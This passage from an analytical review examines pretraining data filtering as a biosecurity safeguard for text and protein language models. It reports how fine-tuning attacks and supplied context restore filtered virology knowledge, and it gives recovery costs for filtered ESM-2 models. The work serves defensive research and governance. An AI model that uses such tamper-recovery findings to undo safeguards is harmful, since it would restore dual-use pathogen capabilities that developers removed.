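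The Wikipedia result supports this explanation. Shilov and colleagues also measured recovery by loss, but they had trained their model only on Wikipedia, so it had already learned how the articles are written. Biology was all it had left to learn from fine-tuning on biology articles, and recovery took 85 million tokens even though the model was tiny.

The exam results in Glarou and Jaggi's study support the same conclusion. The longer attack on their largest model used about 16 million tokens, eight times what the DETER model needed to catch up in loss on medical papers. Afterwards, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, so loss on papers and performance on questions did not recover together.

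The domain also matters. Medicine appears all over the web, in articles about diet, sport, ageing and pets, and shares much of its content with biology, so a model can lose a fifth of its training text and still have a good foundation for relearning medicine. WMDP-Bio tests more specialised facts, which the *Deep Ignorance* filter targeted closely.

For the same reason, the strictness of the filters can't explain the result in any simple way. Glarou and Jaggi removed more than twice as large a share of the data as *Deep Ignorance* did, yet their filter failed sooner. The result depends on how much relevant text remains rather than how much the developer deletes.

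Model size is a weak explanation too, since larger models were no harder to restore in Glarou and Jaggi's tests. The amount of training may explain more. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on about 27 times as many tokens as theirs, so a filtered model had more to catch up on. Glarou and Jaggi also looked for the least effort needed to reach a fixed target, while *Deep Ignorance* ran a few long attacks and recorded how much the models recovered.

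For biosecurity, question accuracy is the more relevant measure, because an attacker wants correct facts, not the style of a journal. The figure of 0.10 million tokens therefore probably understates how many tokens it takes to restore useful knowledge, while the 305 million may overstate it. DETER's twentyfold gain comes from the measure that makes the attack look easier, so nobody knows whether it would hold on questions about viruses.

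### A common test

A fair comparison would train all the safeguards on one corpus, with the same forget domain and the same model sizes. It would also need to separate knowledge from style. Roland and colleagues did this in part by including general scientific papers in the core data, so that their virology papers differed from the rest in content and not in format. Testers could also give the unfiltered model the same fine-tuning and track the difference

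gap(n) = K(U_n) − K(F_n),

where U_n and F_n are the unfiltered and filtered models after n tokens of fine-tuning, and K is the score on the forget domain. Whatever both models learn about style or exam technique then largely cancels out. K should include questions that the model answers in its own words, not only multiple-choice ones. Testers would also have to search equally hard for the cheapest attack on each safeguard, repeat the pretraining to measure chance variation, and report the damage to neighbouring subjects.

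As a smaller first experiment, another group could repeat the long attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which EleutherAI has published, and record both loss and question accuracy throughout. If loss recovered almost immediately while accuracy lagged, the difference in metrics would explain most of the disagreement.

The code for token filtering, DETER and the method of Shilov and colleagues is public, so a university group could run the small versions of these experiments on a few GPUs. Results for large models are harder to get. The largest model in the studies of token filtering, DETER and GRAM has 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained it only once. Its virology score with the module switched on was inconsistent with the smaller models' scores, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings. None of these teams has shown that its method works at the scale of a frontier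 model or survives full post-training.

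## What a filtered model can still do

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but a model can also use facts from its prompt. A user can paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to a search tool that fetches one. Once the model has the paper, the filter still protects against misuse only if the model lacks the background to understand it.

Without a passage in its prompt, a model can answer a question only from what its weights store. With a passage, it can also use the information in the text. Filtering keeps certain facts out of the weights, but a model learns to find answers in a passage from all kinds of text, and even the strong filter left more than 90% of the documents in place.

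### Closed book and open book

*Deep Ignorance* tested each model twice on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, once closed-book, with only the question and the options, and once open-book, with the abstract of the relevant paper also in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions, one for each of 1,000 abstracts of dual-use biology papers. The team wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it.

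The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. In its post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine the passage it is given with what it already knows.

The open-book test is easy because the abstract is short and contains the answer, and no other document contradicts it. EleutherAI compares this to a search that always returns exactly the right text. In a real search, a model has to choose between papers that disagree or only partly answer the question, and missing background knowledge would probably hurt it more. The test therefore shows that filtered models can answer questions about a dual-use biology text they are given, but it doesn't show that they can research the subject. A stronger model would probably do better at both.

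The result fits the argument in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect removal of some knowledge does not stop a model from using it once it appears in the prompt. The paper concludes that content filters will still be necessary. This is a problem for open-weight developers, because users can switch off any content filter that comes with the weights. Shilov and colleagues, who collect unwanted knowledge in weights that the developer can delete, expect that models trained with their method could also use such knowledge when a prompt supplies it.

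### Could the user just read the paper?

Many models now run as agents that search the web on their own, so a filtered model might find the missing text even if its user doesn't know what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that the model would probably add little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool without it.

This is convincing if the model only repeats what it finds. A model can also explain technical terms, combine several papers or suggest why an experiment failed, and a novice may be unable to do any of that alone. The question is how large the uplift is, meaning the difference

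uplift = S(internet and model) − S(internet),

where S is how well people do with the given resources. If *Deep Ignorance* is right, the uplift from a filtered model with a search tool should be close to zero.

The uplift from ordinary, unfiltered models can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

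Some of this advantage may come from finding the right source faster. In one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key paper, and they think this reduced how much the models could help. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which suggests that much of the reasoning came from the models.

The uplift was much smaller in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers cannot explain the result.

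Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect. Models did help people get further. A larger share of the group with models succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

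The footnote's argument therefore holds up fairly well for hands-on work with the models of mid-2025, but not for problems people can solve at a desk. Neither study used newer models, which may help more. The studies also didn't use filtered models, so some of the uplift Zhang and colleagues measured may come from knowledge that a filter would remove.

A filtered model would probably help less, especially with troubleshooting. It can explain a paragraph it is given, but it may fail to identify an outdated method or suggest what to search for next. Rathi and Radford found a related problem in small models trained on text without medical words, which could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. However, those questions came without a passage containing the answer, and document filtering leaves a model with far more background knowledge than the token filtering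 they used.

A trial with three groups could settle this. All three would have the internet. One would also have a filtered model with a search tool, and another would have an unfiltered model with the same tool. If the filtered model's users did no better than the group with only the internet, *Deep Ignorance* would be right. If they did as well as the unfiltered model's users, filtering would offer little protection once a model can search.

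### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes a subject, whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did much worse on the open-book test when circuit breaking was added, even though the prompt contained the answers. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either safeguard did alone. No combination tested in the paper withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied context.

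Even harmless fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking. If a hospital took a model that had both data filtering and circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on the hospital's own letters, it would probably keep only the effect of the filtering.

Circuit breaking also interferes with legitimate work while it remains in place. A model with filtered training data but no circuit breaking can still summarize a new virology paper for a doctor. *Deep Ignorance* treats this as an advantage for hosted models, because a company could connect the model to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only. A university group could do the same with an open model and its own library, but it could not stop anyone else who has the weights from connecting a different library. A small developer therefore has to decide whether blocking casual misuse is worth making the model less useful to researchers.

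### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering seems to work less well against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text that scored 0. After safety training and fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

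They got better results by adding text. Including harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers reduced the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and moral lessons to 20.0%. They conclude that "safety is not about censorship." Their rewriting deliberately preserves facts, which makes sense for teaching a model about historical atrocities but would not help with dangerous biology, where the facts themselves are the problem.

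In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on cleaned web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25% of the data. They then tried to make the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting a model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

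| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but easier to correct. Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement,

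Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the model represents concept i. A value near 1 means that the concept almost coincides with another one, so suppressing it also disturbs the other. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. In the larger models, toxic training data made it easier to detect toxicity from the activations, which fits the explanation.

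Strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the model trained with toxic data, so the fairest comparison is at weak steering, where the damage was about equal. The benefit also disappears if someone downloads the weights and leaves out the steering, since they then have the more toxic of the two models.

*Deep Ignorance* reconciles these findings with its own by separating knowledge, which depends on precise facts, from propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The chance that a model gives real help with a harmful request can be written as

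P(help) = P(tries) · P(correct | tries).

Filtering toxic text is meant to make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it sometimes has the opposite effect. Filtering scientific text reduces what the model knows, and a model that accepts every request but can only guess at virology is still not much help.

Rathi and Radford's work on refusals supports the same conclusion. A filtered model can refuse medical questions because their words are unfamiliar, but toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in the harmless sentences the model was trained on.

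The evidence for this hypothesis is suggestive but not conclusive, because the studies measured different things. Maini and Li and their colleagues mainly measured how models behaved, whereas *Deep Ignorance* measured whether models without the usual safety training answered correctly. *Safety Pretraining* was the source of the toxicity-filtered model that *Deep Ignorance* found only slightly resistant to fine-tuning. One kind of prompt attack also worked much better on that model than on its unfiltered counterpart, according to a grader that considered both whether the model was willing to answer and whether its answer was correct. This supports the hypothesis, but the requests covered many kinds of harm and did not test precise knowledge separately.

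Several results could refute this claim. A filter for toxic text might give lasting protection against fine-tuning, or a filter for precise science might miss very little and still fail to give that protection. Larger models might also infer the missing science from related subjects. The clearest test would apply both kinds of filter to the same model, add the same safety training, and measure willingness and correctness separately for each.

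Reading closely, planning and finding mistakes are general skills rather than facts or propensities. A model learns them from almost everything in its training data, so removing one subject leaves them largely intact.

### What legitimate users lose

A broad biothreat filter also removes knowledge that doctors, public-health officials and vaccine researchers use. Most of the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* filters deleted from the data for the last phase of training were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology. Random samples of deleted documents also included an article about why the body rejects transplanted lungs, a question about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria, and a news report on Ebola.

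Text about vaccines and COVID-19 is probably at particular risk of being filtered out. The team used a language model to label web pages for the classifier. They told it to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. The strong filter would also delete a vaccination guide that contained "inactivated vaccine" and one other listed term. But the appendix shows only two deleted documents from each source, too few to estimate how much medical or public-health text the filter removed.

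The tests of harmless biology measure little of this loss because they leave out virology and medical genetics. A model could score well on textbook biology and still be unable to explain how a vaccine works or help investigate an outbreak. *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

A developer could test the filtered and unfiltered models on questions that its users actually ask, with and without a relevant document. If the filtered model fails only without the document, a public-health office could compensate by supplying its own guidelines. If it also fails with the document, the office needs a narrower filter or another model. Without such a test, users may not notice what is missing. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a question about dry lips by mentioning cancer and heart disease, and the answer sounded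 plausible enough to worry a patient. Their filter removed medicine as a whole, so a biothreat filter should do less damage.

Deciding what to remove is partly a value judgement. Suppose that B is the benefit lost by deleting a harmless document and H is the harm of keeping a hazardous one. If p is the probability that a document is hazardous, deletion makes sense when

p · H > (1 − p) · B, or p > B / (B + H).

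The classifier's threshold of 0.0105 would be right if keeping a hazardous document were about 94 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. A hospital that considered it only 10 times as bad would set the threshold at about 0.09. Nobody has measured either harm, and both vary from document to document. Deleting a vaccination guide does more harm than deleting a page about basketball, so a single threshold for the whole corpus is crude.

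*Deep Ignorance* does not address this question and uses an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, as its target. One of the benchmark's questions is about mutations in bird flu viruses that spread between mammals through the air. Laboratories that monitor bird flu need this knowledge to recognise a dangerous strain, but it could also interest someone who wants to make one. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes with oil reports and basketball pages, but someone would still have to decide whether a model should know about these mutations.

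## Filtered sequence data in biological models

A text filter has to classify each document by subject, and it can make mistakes. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, deleted a news report about oil prices. Many small open-weight developers, often academic groups, have an easier task because they train on protein or DNA sequences. The databases they use record which organism each sequence came from, so they can exclude viral sequences by label.

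### What the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. During training, the software hides some of the letters, and a protein language model learns to predict them from the rest. The developer minimises

L = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all letters outside M), summed over i in M,

where M is the set of hidden positions and xᵢ is the letter that belongs at position i. A model that guessed evenly among 20 letters would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, the unit for losses that use natural logarithms.

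Evolution tends to discard proteins that don't work, so a model that predicts a protein's letters well has learned something about which proteins function. Researchers use such models to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, to predict a protein's shape and to design new proteins. DNA models work similarly, with a four-letter alphabet. Evo 2, for example, can read up to a million letters at once and helps classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

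The same abilities are dual-use when the protein belongs to a virus, since they could help a laboratory design a vaccine or help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers typically publish biological models as open weights, and that their small size makes them easy to train, share and modify. A deployment-time filter is therefore of as little use for these models as for an open chatbot.

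### Filtering by label

Selecting proteins by taxonomic label (the source organism's place in the tree of life) requires no trained classifier. Some labels are wrong, but which organism a protein comes from is a factual question, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a paper on bird flu is hazardous.

Labels alone can miss relevant sequences, because some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones. A stricter filter also removes close matches. It deletes a sequence x when

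label(x) ∈ V, or sim(x, v) ≥ t for some v in V,

where V is the set of unwanted sequences, sim measures how similar two sequences are, and t is the chosen threshold.

A taxonomic label shows which organism a protein comes from but not whether it is dangerous. Many viruses infect only bacteria, and vaccine researchers need data on the ones that infect people. Filtering by these labels produces fewer mistakes than filtering text, but the developer still has to decide how much useful biological data to give up.

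### What the developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is a public protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, related to a larger model with 98 billion. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team filtered its training data. They listed about 4 million viral sequences and sequences from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, then removed the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched an entry. ESM3-open also accepts keywords that describe what a protein should do, and the team deleted 14% of these because of links to viruses or toxins.

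The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The filter therefore removed only about 0.4% of the sequences, if the removed sequences and the total were counted in the same way.

To measure the effect, the team trained a second model with the same amount of compute and no filter. Both models ranked mutations by how much harm they would do, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

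ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of mutations and dᵢ is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Filtering lowered the average from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on others.

A score of 0.17 is about what a standard table of amino-acid substitutions achieves without any information about the protein in question. Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open contains essentially no information about how the tested viral proteins evolved. Other abilities declined much less. The average score on a structure-prediction test with viral proteins fell from 0.60 to 0.56, perhaps because viral proteins fold according to the same physical rules as other proteins.

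*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that ESM3-open's internal representations still separate viral proteins from those of cells, although the model never trained on viral sequences. The viral proteins seem to stand out because they are unfamiliar to the model. Filtered models could therefore be useful for screening, for instance as a supplement to tools that look for matches with known viruses.

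The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with partners. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The trained model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in the laboratory.

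This fits the filter's purpose, but the team reports no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so some of the failure could come from the difficulty of predicting viruses rather than from the missing data. Black and colleagues (2025) later improved some of the excluded abilities with further training. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, however, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

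Some developers rely on safeguards other than filtering. In May 2026, Biohub, an American research organisation, released a family of protein models called ESMC. *ESMC 6B hf* (Biohub, 2026), the page that accompanies the largest model, describes misuse tests before release and guardrails on Biohub's own platform that restrict sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins. It doesn't mention removing viral data, though Biohub may have done so. The guardrails protect only the hosted version, so for downloaded copies Biohub has to rely on its judgement that the model was safe to publish.

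### The ESM-2 experiment

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues released the comparison missing for Evo 2, but for another family of models. They trained protein models with and without viral data, using the design of ESM-2, one of the most widely used protein language models. The models came in five sizes (8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters), and all had the same training budget.

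The team defined nested sets of proteins and used the four broadest as filters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. The next removed only the viral proteins, the third only those from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest only those from viruses that infect humans. The team did not try the two narrowest filters at 3 billion parameters.

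Each model then faced three tasks:

- In language modelling, it predicted hidden amino acids in proteins it had not trained on.
- In mutation effect prediction, it ranked mutations, and the team compared the order with laboratory measurements, as in the ESM3-open test.
- In contact prediction, the team used its internal signals to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

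Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins. On mutations, the effect was clear only for the two largest models. When the filter removed all viral proteins, the average correlation fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The precision of contact prediction for viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

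Performance on other proteins barely changed. The language-modelling loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's, a difference of less than 1% in uncertainty about each hidden letter. Contact prediction for non-viral proteins improved slightly at some sizes, including the two largest.

ESM3-open's correlation on viral mutations fell by 0.11. With 1.4 billion parameters, it is between the two ESM-2 models that lost 0.068 and 0.124 in size. Two teams with different models therefore found similar losses, though the close match may be partly luck because the filters and sets of measurements differed somewhat.

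The effect of filtering grew with scale, as it did in text models. Filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.071 for the filtered model and 0.196 for the unfiltered one. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

One virus family accounts for most of the average loss of 0.124, and the filter had almost no measurable effect on some others. The models tended to lose most on the viruses that the unfiltered versions predicted best, which makes sense because a filter can't remove an ability that the model would never have acquired. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so filtering a stronger model might remove more. That weakness also means that a low score after filtering isn't always due to the filter.

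A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses cut 0.11% of the entries and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, which means the model became about 11% more uncertain about each hidden letter. The strictest filter cut 4.8% of the entries, about 42 times as many, and raised the loss by 0.161 nats, or about 17% more uncertainty. A university group that studies viruses of bacteria or crops could use the narrow filter and keep the data it needs. For a group with no interest in viruses, the strictest filter is better because it did almost no damage elsewhere and its advantage grew with model size.

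The team trained each model only once and used a single design, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance. The models also trained for less time than the original ESM-2, and the gap was still widening when training stopped, so the effect may have been larger after full training. More fundamentally, the three tasks measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how much a given fall in correlation reduces the risk that someone designs a dangerous virus.

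### Full recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models and recorded when each one matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computing cost at the team's assumed price of $4 per H100-hour. Most entries are ranges because the team tested the models at intervals and knows only that recovery happened between two tests.

| Parameters | Language modelling | Mutation effects |
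|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

Filtered text models recovered only partly after about $50 of fine-tuning. The filtered biological models caught up completely on average, although some remained as much as 0.136 behind on individual sets of mutations. Recovery made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gain.

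Larger models needed more data to recover and more computation for each step. They learned faster from each example, but not enough to offset the larger gap they had to close.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a filtered model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though the models would probably have to be very large. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of restoring language modelling rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, restoring a filtered protein model with 98 billion parameters would cost about $1,500 to $2,600. Extending the trend that far is speculative, but even a cost several times higher would not stop a funded group. Few academic groups can train a model of that size to begin with.

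The test may also overstate the cost, because the team tried only one kind of fine-tuning and cheaper methods may exist. Some protein models look up related sequences each time they run, much as a chatbot with a search tool looks up papers. Filtering may do little to limit such models because the lookup can supply what was filtered out, just as filtered text models did well when the prompt contained the answer.

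### Why the missing data is no obstacle

The best defence of filtering in text models is that good data is hard to assemble. That difficulty hardly exists for viral proteins, because scientists have shared sequences in public databases for decades.

Sequence databases label their entries, so a developer can easily find and remove every viral protein without reading any papers. Anyone who wants to undo the filtering can just as easily use the same labels to find those proteins and put them back.

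Protein models also have different likely users from chatbots. Filtering may still stop a novice who wants plain answers from a chatbot about viruses, but a protein model outputs scores and strings of letters, which are of little use to someone without training in biology and access to a laboratory. People who could misuse a protein model are therefore more likely to be able to fine-tune it, or to know someone who can. They may not need to fine-tune it, because other ESM models were trained on viral proteins.

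Premise 3, that the removal survives tampering, therefore fails more clearly for protein models than for text. Filtering is still worth doing when it costs a developer almost nothing, because the model then doesn't come with these abilities ready to use. But funders and regulators would be wrong to treat it as a lasting barrier.

Other kinds of biological data are much harder to get. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Measuring how mutations change a virus's behavior takes skilled people and laboratory time, and much of this data doesn't exist yet. Some researchers therefore want to control it before anyone publishes it.

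### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in *Science* in February as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. They wrote it after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, says more narrowly that they endorsed data controls in general. A smaller group proposed the five levels as a design for those controls.

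The levels resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories in name only. They sort data by how much it might help a model learn worrying abilities:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
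| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on enhanced variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

A secure environment, or trusted research environment, keeps the data in one place. Approved researchers send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check may leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way in England, Wales and the United States, though not to train large AI models.

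Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review each classification within a fixed time, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, unlike many earlier American rules on risky research.

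The framework would apply only to newly created data. This avoids a futile attempt to withdraw sequences that people have already copied, but the rules would not have prevented the recovery in the ESM-2 experiment. They would matter for models trained on laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet. The rules would make it harder to improve an existing filtered model beyond what public data allows, but no harder to restore it to that level.

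Whether this is enough depends on which data a dangerous ability needs. The framework assumes that measurements of what viruses do are especially important, because sequences alone reveal too little about how a virus behaves in a body. The ESM-2 results partly support the framework. When the team removed only some viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at those viruses, so ability in one family seems to depend on data from that family. But the models also learned to rank mutations from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness this way, and that the levels would need revision if sequences turned out to be enough. Aaron Maiwald co-wrote both the ESM-2 study and the companion paper, so the study's support for the framework is not entirely independent.

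The framework would help some open-weight developers and restrict others. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if attackers can't get the data for adversarial fine-tuning, developers can publish models with fewer worries and simpler safeguards. Groups that use only open data would get this benefit without giving anything up. Those that train on the most hazardous data would have to do so inside a secure environment and couldn't take the weights out, so they could publish their findings but not their models.

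### Who would get access

Controls on data also conflict with how biologists are used to working. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes research data as a public good when discussing US rules that favour sharing while protecting sensitive material. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that most data should stay open, but even a narrow restriction could do harm if it delayed work on a new disease.

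*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but raises this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant, ongoing outbreak. This exemption would probably have covered the coronavirus once its spread was obvious. But in the first weeks, someone would have had to decide that the outbreak was significant enough, and researchers might also have needed restricted data on related viruses that were not causing an outbreak. An exemption that starts automatically and covers close relatives would answer much of this objection.

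Cost is a more lasting difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues say secure environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI models, and small laboratories could not comply without help. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform and suggest user fees could support its operation. Even modest fees could exclude a university group with little funding, and an American platform might not serve researchers in poorer countries, some of whom work closest to new outbreaks. These researchers could contribute samples and measurements to the system but be unable to afford to train a model there.

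Delays would also hurt small groups most. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken months to decide on requests for human genetic data. A large institute can work on something else or hire staff to handle applications, while a doctoral student may lose much of a project. The proposed deadlines and appeals would help only if the board has enough staff to handle them.

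Giving poorer institutions free or subsidised access, and letting local organisations vouch for their researchers, would answer part of the objection. Local vouching would also make the system harder to secure, since each additional organisation that can approve users is another place where a check may fail. The rules would have to apply widely to work. If one country with major laboratories kept publishing the restricted kinds of data, anyone could download them there, while careful researchers elsewhere would still have to apply for access.

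Another approach is to control the models instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a January 2026 plan from NTI, an American security nonprofit, under which access to a biological AI tool would depend on the tool's risk. The plan would also cover models trained on old public data, which the data levels don't. But a developer can't limit who uses a model after publishing its weights, so the plan would rule out open release for the riskiest tools.

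## Which tools are public goods, and who can use them

Premise 4 requires that small developers be able to use safeguards someone else has paid for, whereas controls on biological data work by keeping some people out. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $39,000, and collecting the labelled papers for its filter cost far more. If one group does this work and shares the results, others can avoid much of the expense.

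### What makes something a public good

A public good has two properties. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that the owner cannot easily keep anyone from using it. Bread has neither. When n people share X loaves, their portions must add up to the total,

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X,

whereas each person can use the whole of a public good, so xᵢ = X for everyone. A street lamp comes close to this. Economists call something non-rival a club good if the owner can still turn people away, as a film-streaming service does.

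All the tools in the table are non-rival because people can copy them as files. Whether a tool is also non-excludable depends on its owner, who can keep the file private but cannot take it back after publishing it. Using a free tool also takes computing power and staff time, which are private goods.

| Tool | Can anyone get it? | What each user still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Filter code | Yes, EleutherAI published its code | Adapting it and running it |
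| Trained classifier | Only if its developer publishes it | Running it, or training a new one |
| Filtered corpus | Only if its developer publishes it | Training a model on it |
| Filtered base model | Yes for the *Deep Ignorance* models and ESM3-open | Fine-tuning it and living with its weaknesses |
| Hardening method | Yes, for methods with published code | More training and some loss of usefulness |
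| Tamper test suite | Yes, TamperBench is open source | Computing time for the attacks |

### What EleutherAI shared and what it kept

EleutherAI made most of its work on *Deep Ignorance* a public good. Anyone can download the code for the filter and the tests, and 18 language models. The models include filtered and unfiltered versions, copies with circuit breaking, and four saved before annealing, the final phase of training. The team also published the mixes of documents for both phases of training. *Deep Ignorance* links to these mixes where it describes the data before filtering, so they may be unfiltered, and a developer should check their contents before using them as a filtered corpus.

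The models saved before annealing could be especially useful to a group that can't afford a full training run. They have already seen 500 of the 550 billion tokens, so the group would pay only for the rest:

(50 / 550) · 15,632 ≈ 1,420 GPU-hours,

or about $3,600 at $2.50 an hour. It could choose its own material for this phase, as long as it filtered that too. But the result would probably still be well behind other models of its size, as EleutherAI's own models are.

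The paper's list of released models does not include the classifier, but a developer who has the labelled documents could train another with little compute. Training the original took 6.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about three hours on one H100 at the speed the team reached in pretraining. Labelling web pages and rewriting papers would take about 88 hours at that speed, and longer in practice because GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training.

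The labelled papers are harder to get. The WMDP project shares its collection of dual-use papers only with people who register, which makes the collection a club good. EleutherAI also withheld the documents its filter removed, "in an abundance of caution".

Such caution makes sense because a filter that recognises documents well enough to delete them can also help someone collect them. The classifier scores each text, and the user decides whether to discard or keep the high-scoring ones. Better precision and recall therefore help attackers as well as careful developers, and an excellent public filter could make good fine-tuning data less scarce for attackers.

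EleutherAI's filter targets only proxy knowledge, which stands in for more dangerous material. A filter built from the dangerous papers themselves would be riskier to publish, so the easiest tools to share target less dangerous knowledge. A broad filter for dual-use virology should still catch many of the more dangerous papers in that field, though nobody has publicly shown how many. Requiring registration for access, as with the WMDP papers, would be a reasonable compromise for more sensitive tools, but a small group without a known institution behind it might struggle to get approval.

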